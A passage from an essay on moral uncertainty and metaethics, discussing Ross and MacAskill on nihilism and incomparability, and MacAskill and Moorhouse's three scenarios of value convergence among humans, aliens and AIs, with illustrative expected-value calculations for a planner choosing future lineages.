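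The philosopher Jacob Ross argued that a rational person may assume, for practical purposes, that nihilism is false. A natural basis for this view is the principle that if some theories favour A over B, and none favours B over A, you should choose A. MacAskill objects that the principle Ross relies on conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to cycles of preference.

A cycle can arise if the planner gives some credence to three incomplete moral theories, each of which compares only one pair of options. Suppose one theory ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and the last ranks C above A. Since only one theory ranks each pair, the planner should follow that theory and choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves her without a best option.

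MacAskill argues that any theory on which some options are incomparable can make the average over moral theories undefined, and that this is a serious problem for the whole project of averaging. The hedge is especially exposed to this problem. If Raz is right that a life of contemplation and a life of action can be incomparable, a planner choosing between a galaxy of monks and a galaxy of explorers has an undefined value in her average even if she is certain that nihilism is false.

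Carlsmith's point about the temples suggests a partial solution. The planner could record what she would want if nihilism were true and give those wants some weight. Her nihilism row would then have numbers in it and look much like her subjectivism row. She would still have to decide how strongly a want should count against a moral reason, and she can't settle that using any theory in the table.

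### Three scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid some of these difficulties by asking directly which minds would converge. They describe three scenarios, in each of which people have good conditions for reflection:

| Scenario | Who would reach the same values and act on them |
|---|---|
| No convergence | Almost nobody who starts with different preferences |
| Human convergence | Humans with one another, but generally not with aliens or AIs |
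| Broad convergence | A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs |

Many people believe in human convergence, which would be a strong reason to prefer a lineage shaped by human values. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less likely than the other two. They think a nearly ideal future is a very narrow target, and that shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to it. Something in the world itself would have to make people converge. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the rest, or people might recognize the value of good experiences by having them. But either of these should also make AIs and aliens converge.

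This reasoning is weaker if a near miss keeps most of the value, because human preferences would then not need to match exactly.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, though, a 30% chance that a human-shaped lineage shares the planner's values is far too high under subjectivism. If the chance is 1%, she has little to lose by introducing alien lineages, and the result is between +0.06 and +0.07 whether she replaces the human-shaped lineage or keeps it and adds eleven alien ones. Replacing it outright is a gain if the chance is below about 17% and a loss if it is above.

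Under broad convergence, the hedge could be worth very little or a great deal, because "a reasonably high fraction" covers a wide range. If 90% of lineages would converge on the right values, a single lineage is nearly enough. With 30% converging on the right values, 10% rivals and 60% easygoers, going from one lineage to twelve would raise expected value from 0.3 to about 0.75.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should act mostly on the assumption of broad convergence. They suggest that without any convergence, a person could gain little even by seeking as much power as possible, which might seem the best plan when nobody else would pursue their values. In their example, someone holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If a lifetime of seeking power multiplied their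 influence by a hundred, the future would achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that, under broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best possible one if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would then add a millionth of the best possible value in expectation (0.00001 × 0.1). Making the future better by a millionth of the best possible value, if humanity survives, would add 0.8 of a millionth (0.8 × 0.000001). They think a dedicated person could achieve more than either of these, and so have more impact than by seeking power in a world without convergence.

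Their numbers are illustrations too, and the comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought a world without convergence was 99 times as likely as broad convergence would need to raise the chance of survival by about one in a thousand, which is much harder for one person. The argument also relies on treating the best futures in the two scenarios as equally valuable, so the problem of comparing value across metaethical positions remains.

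MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second reason, which they call much more debatable. MacAskill expects to care more about what happens under broad convergence, because he thinks he would then probably have strong preferences about the whole cosmos after reflection. Without convergence, his reflective preferences would probably be closer to common sense, and he would have less at stake in distant galaxies.

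A planner who felt the same way could give less weight to the subjectivism row of her table. If she halved that weight, replacing the human-shaped lineage with twelve aliens would change from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of about 0.01. But common-sense preferences can be intense. If, without convergence, she would want the people she loves to live well in a world they recognise, she may care less about distant galaxies but still refuse to risk that world on lineages that don't share her values.
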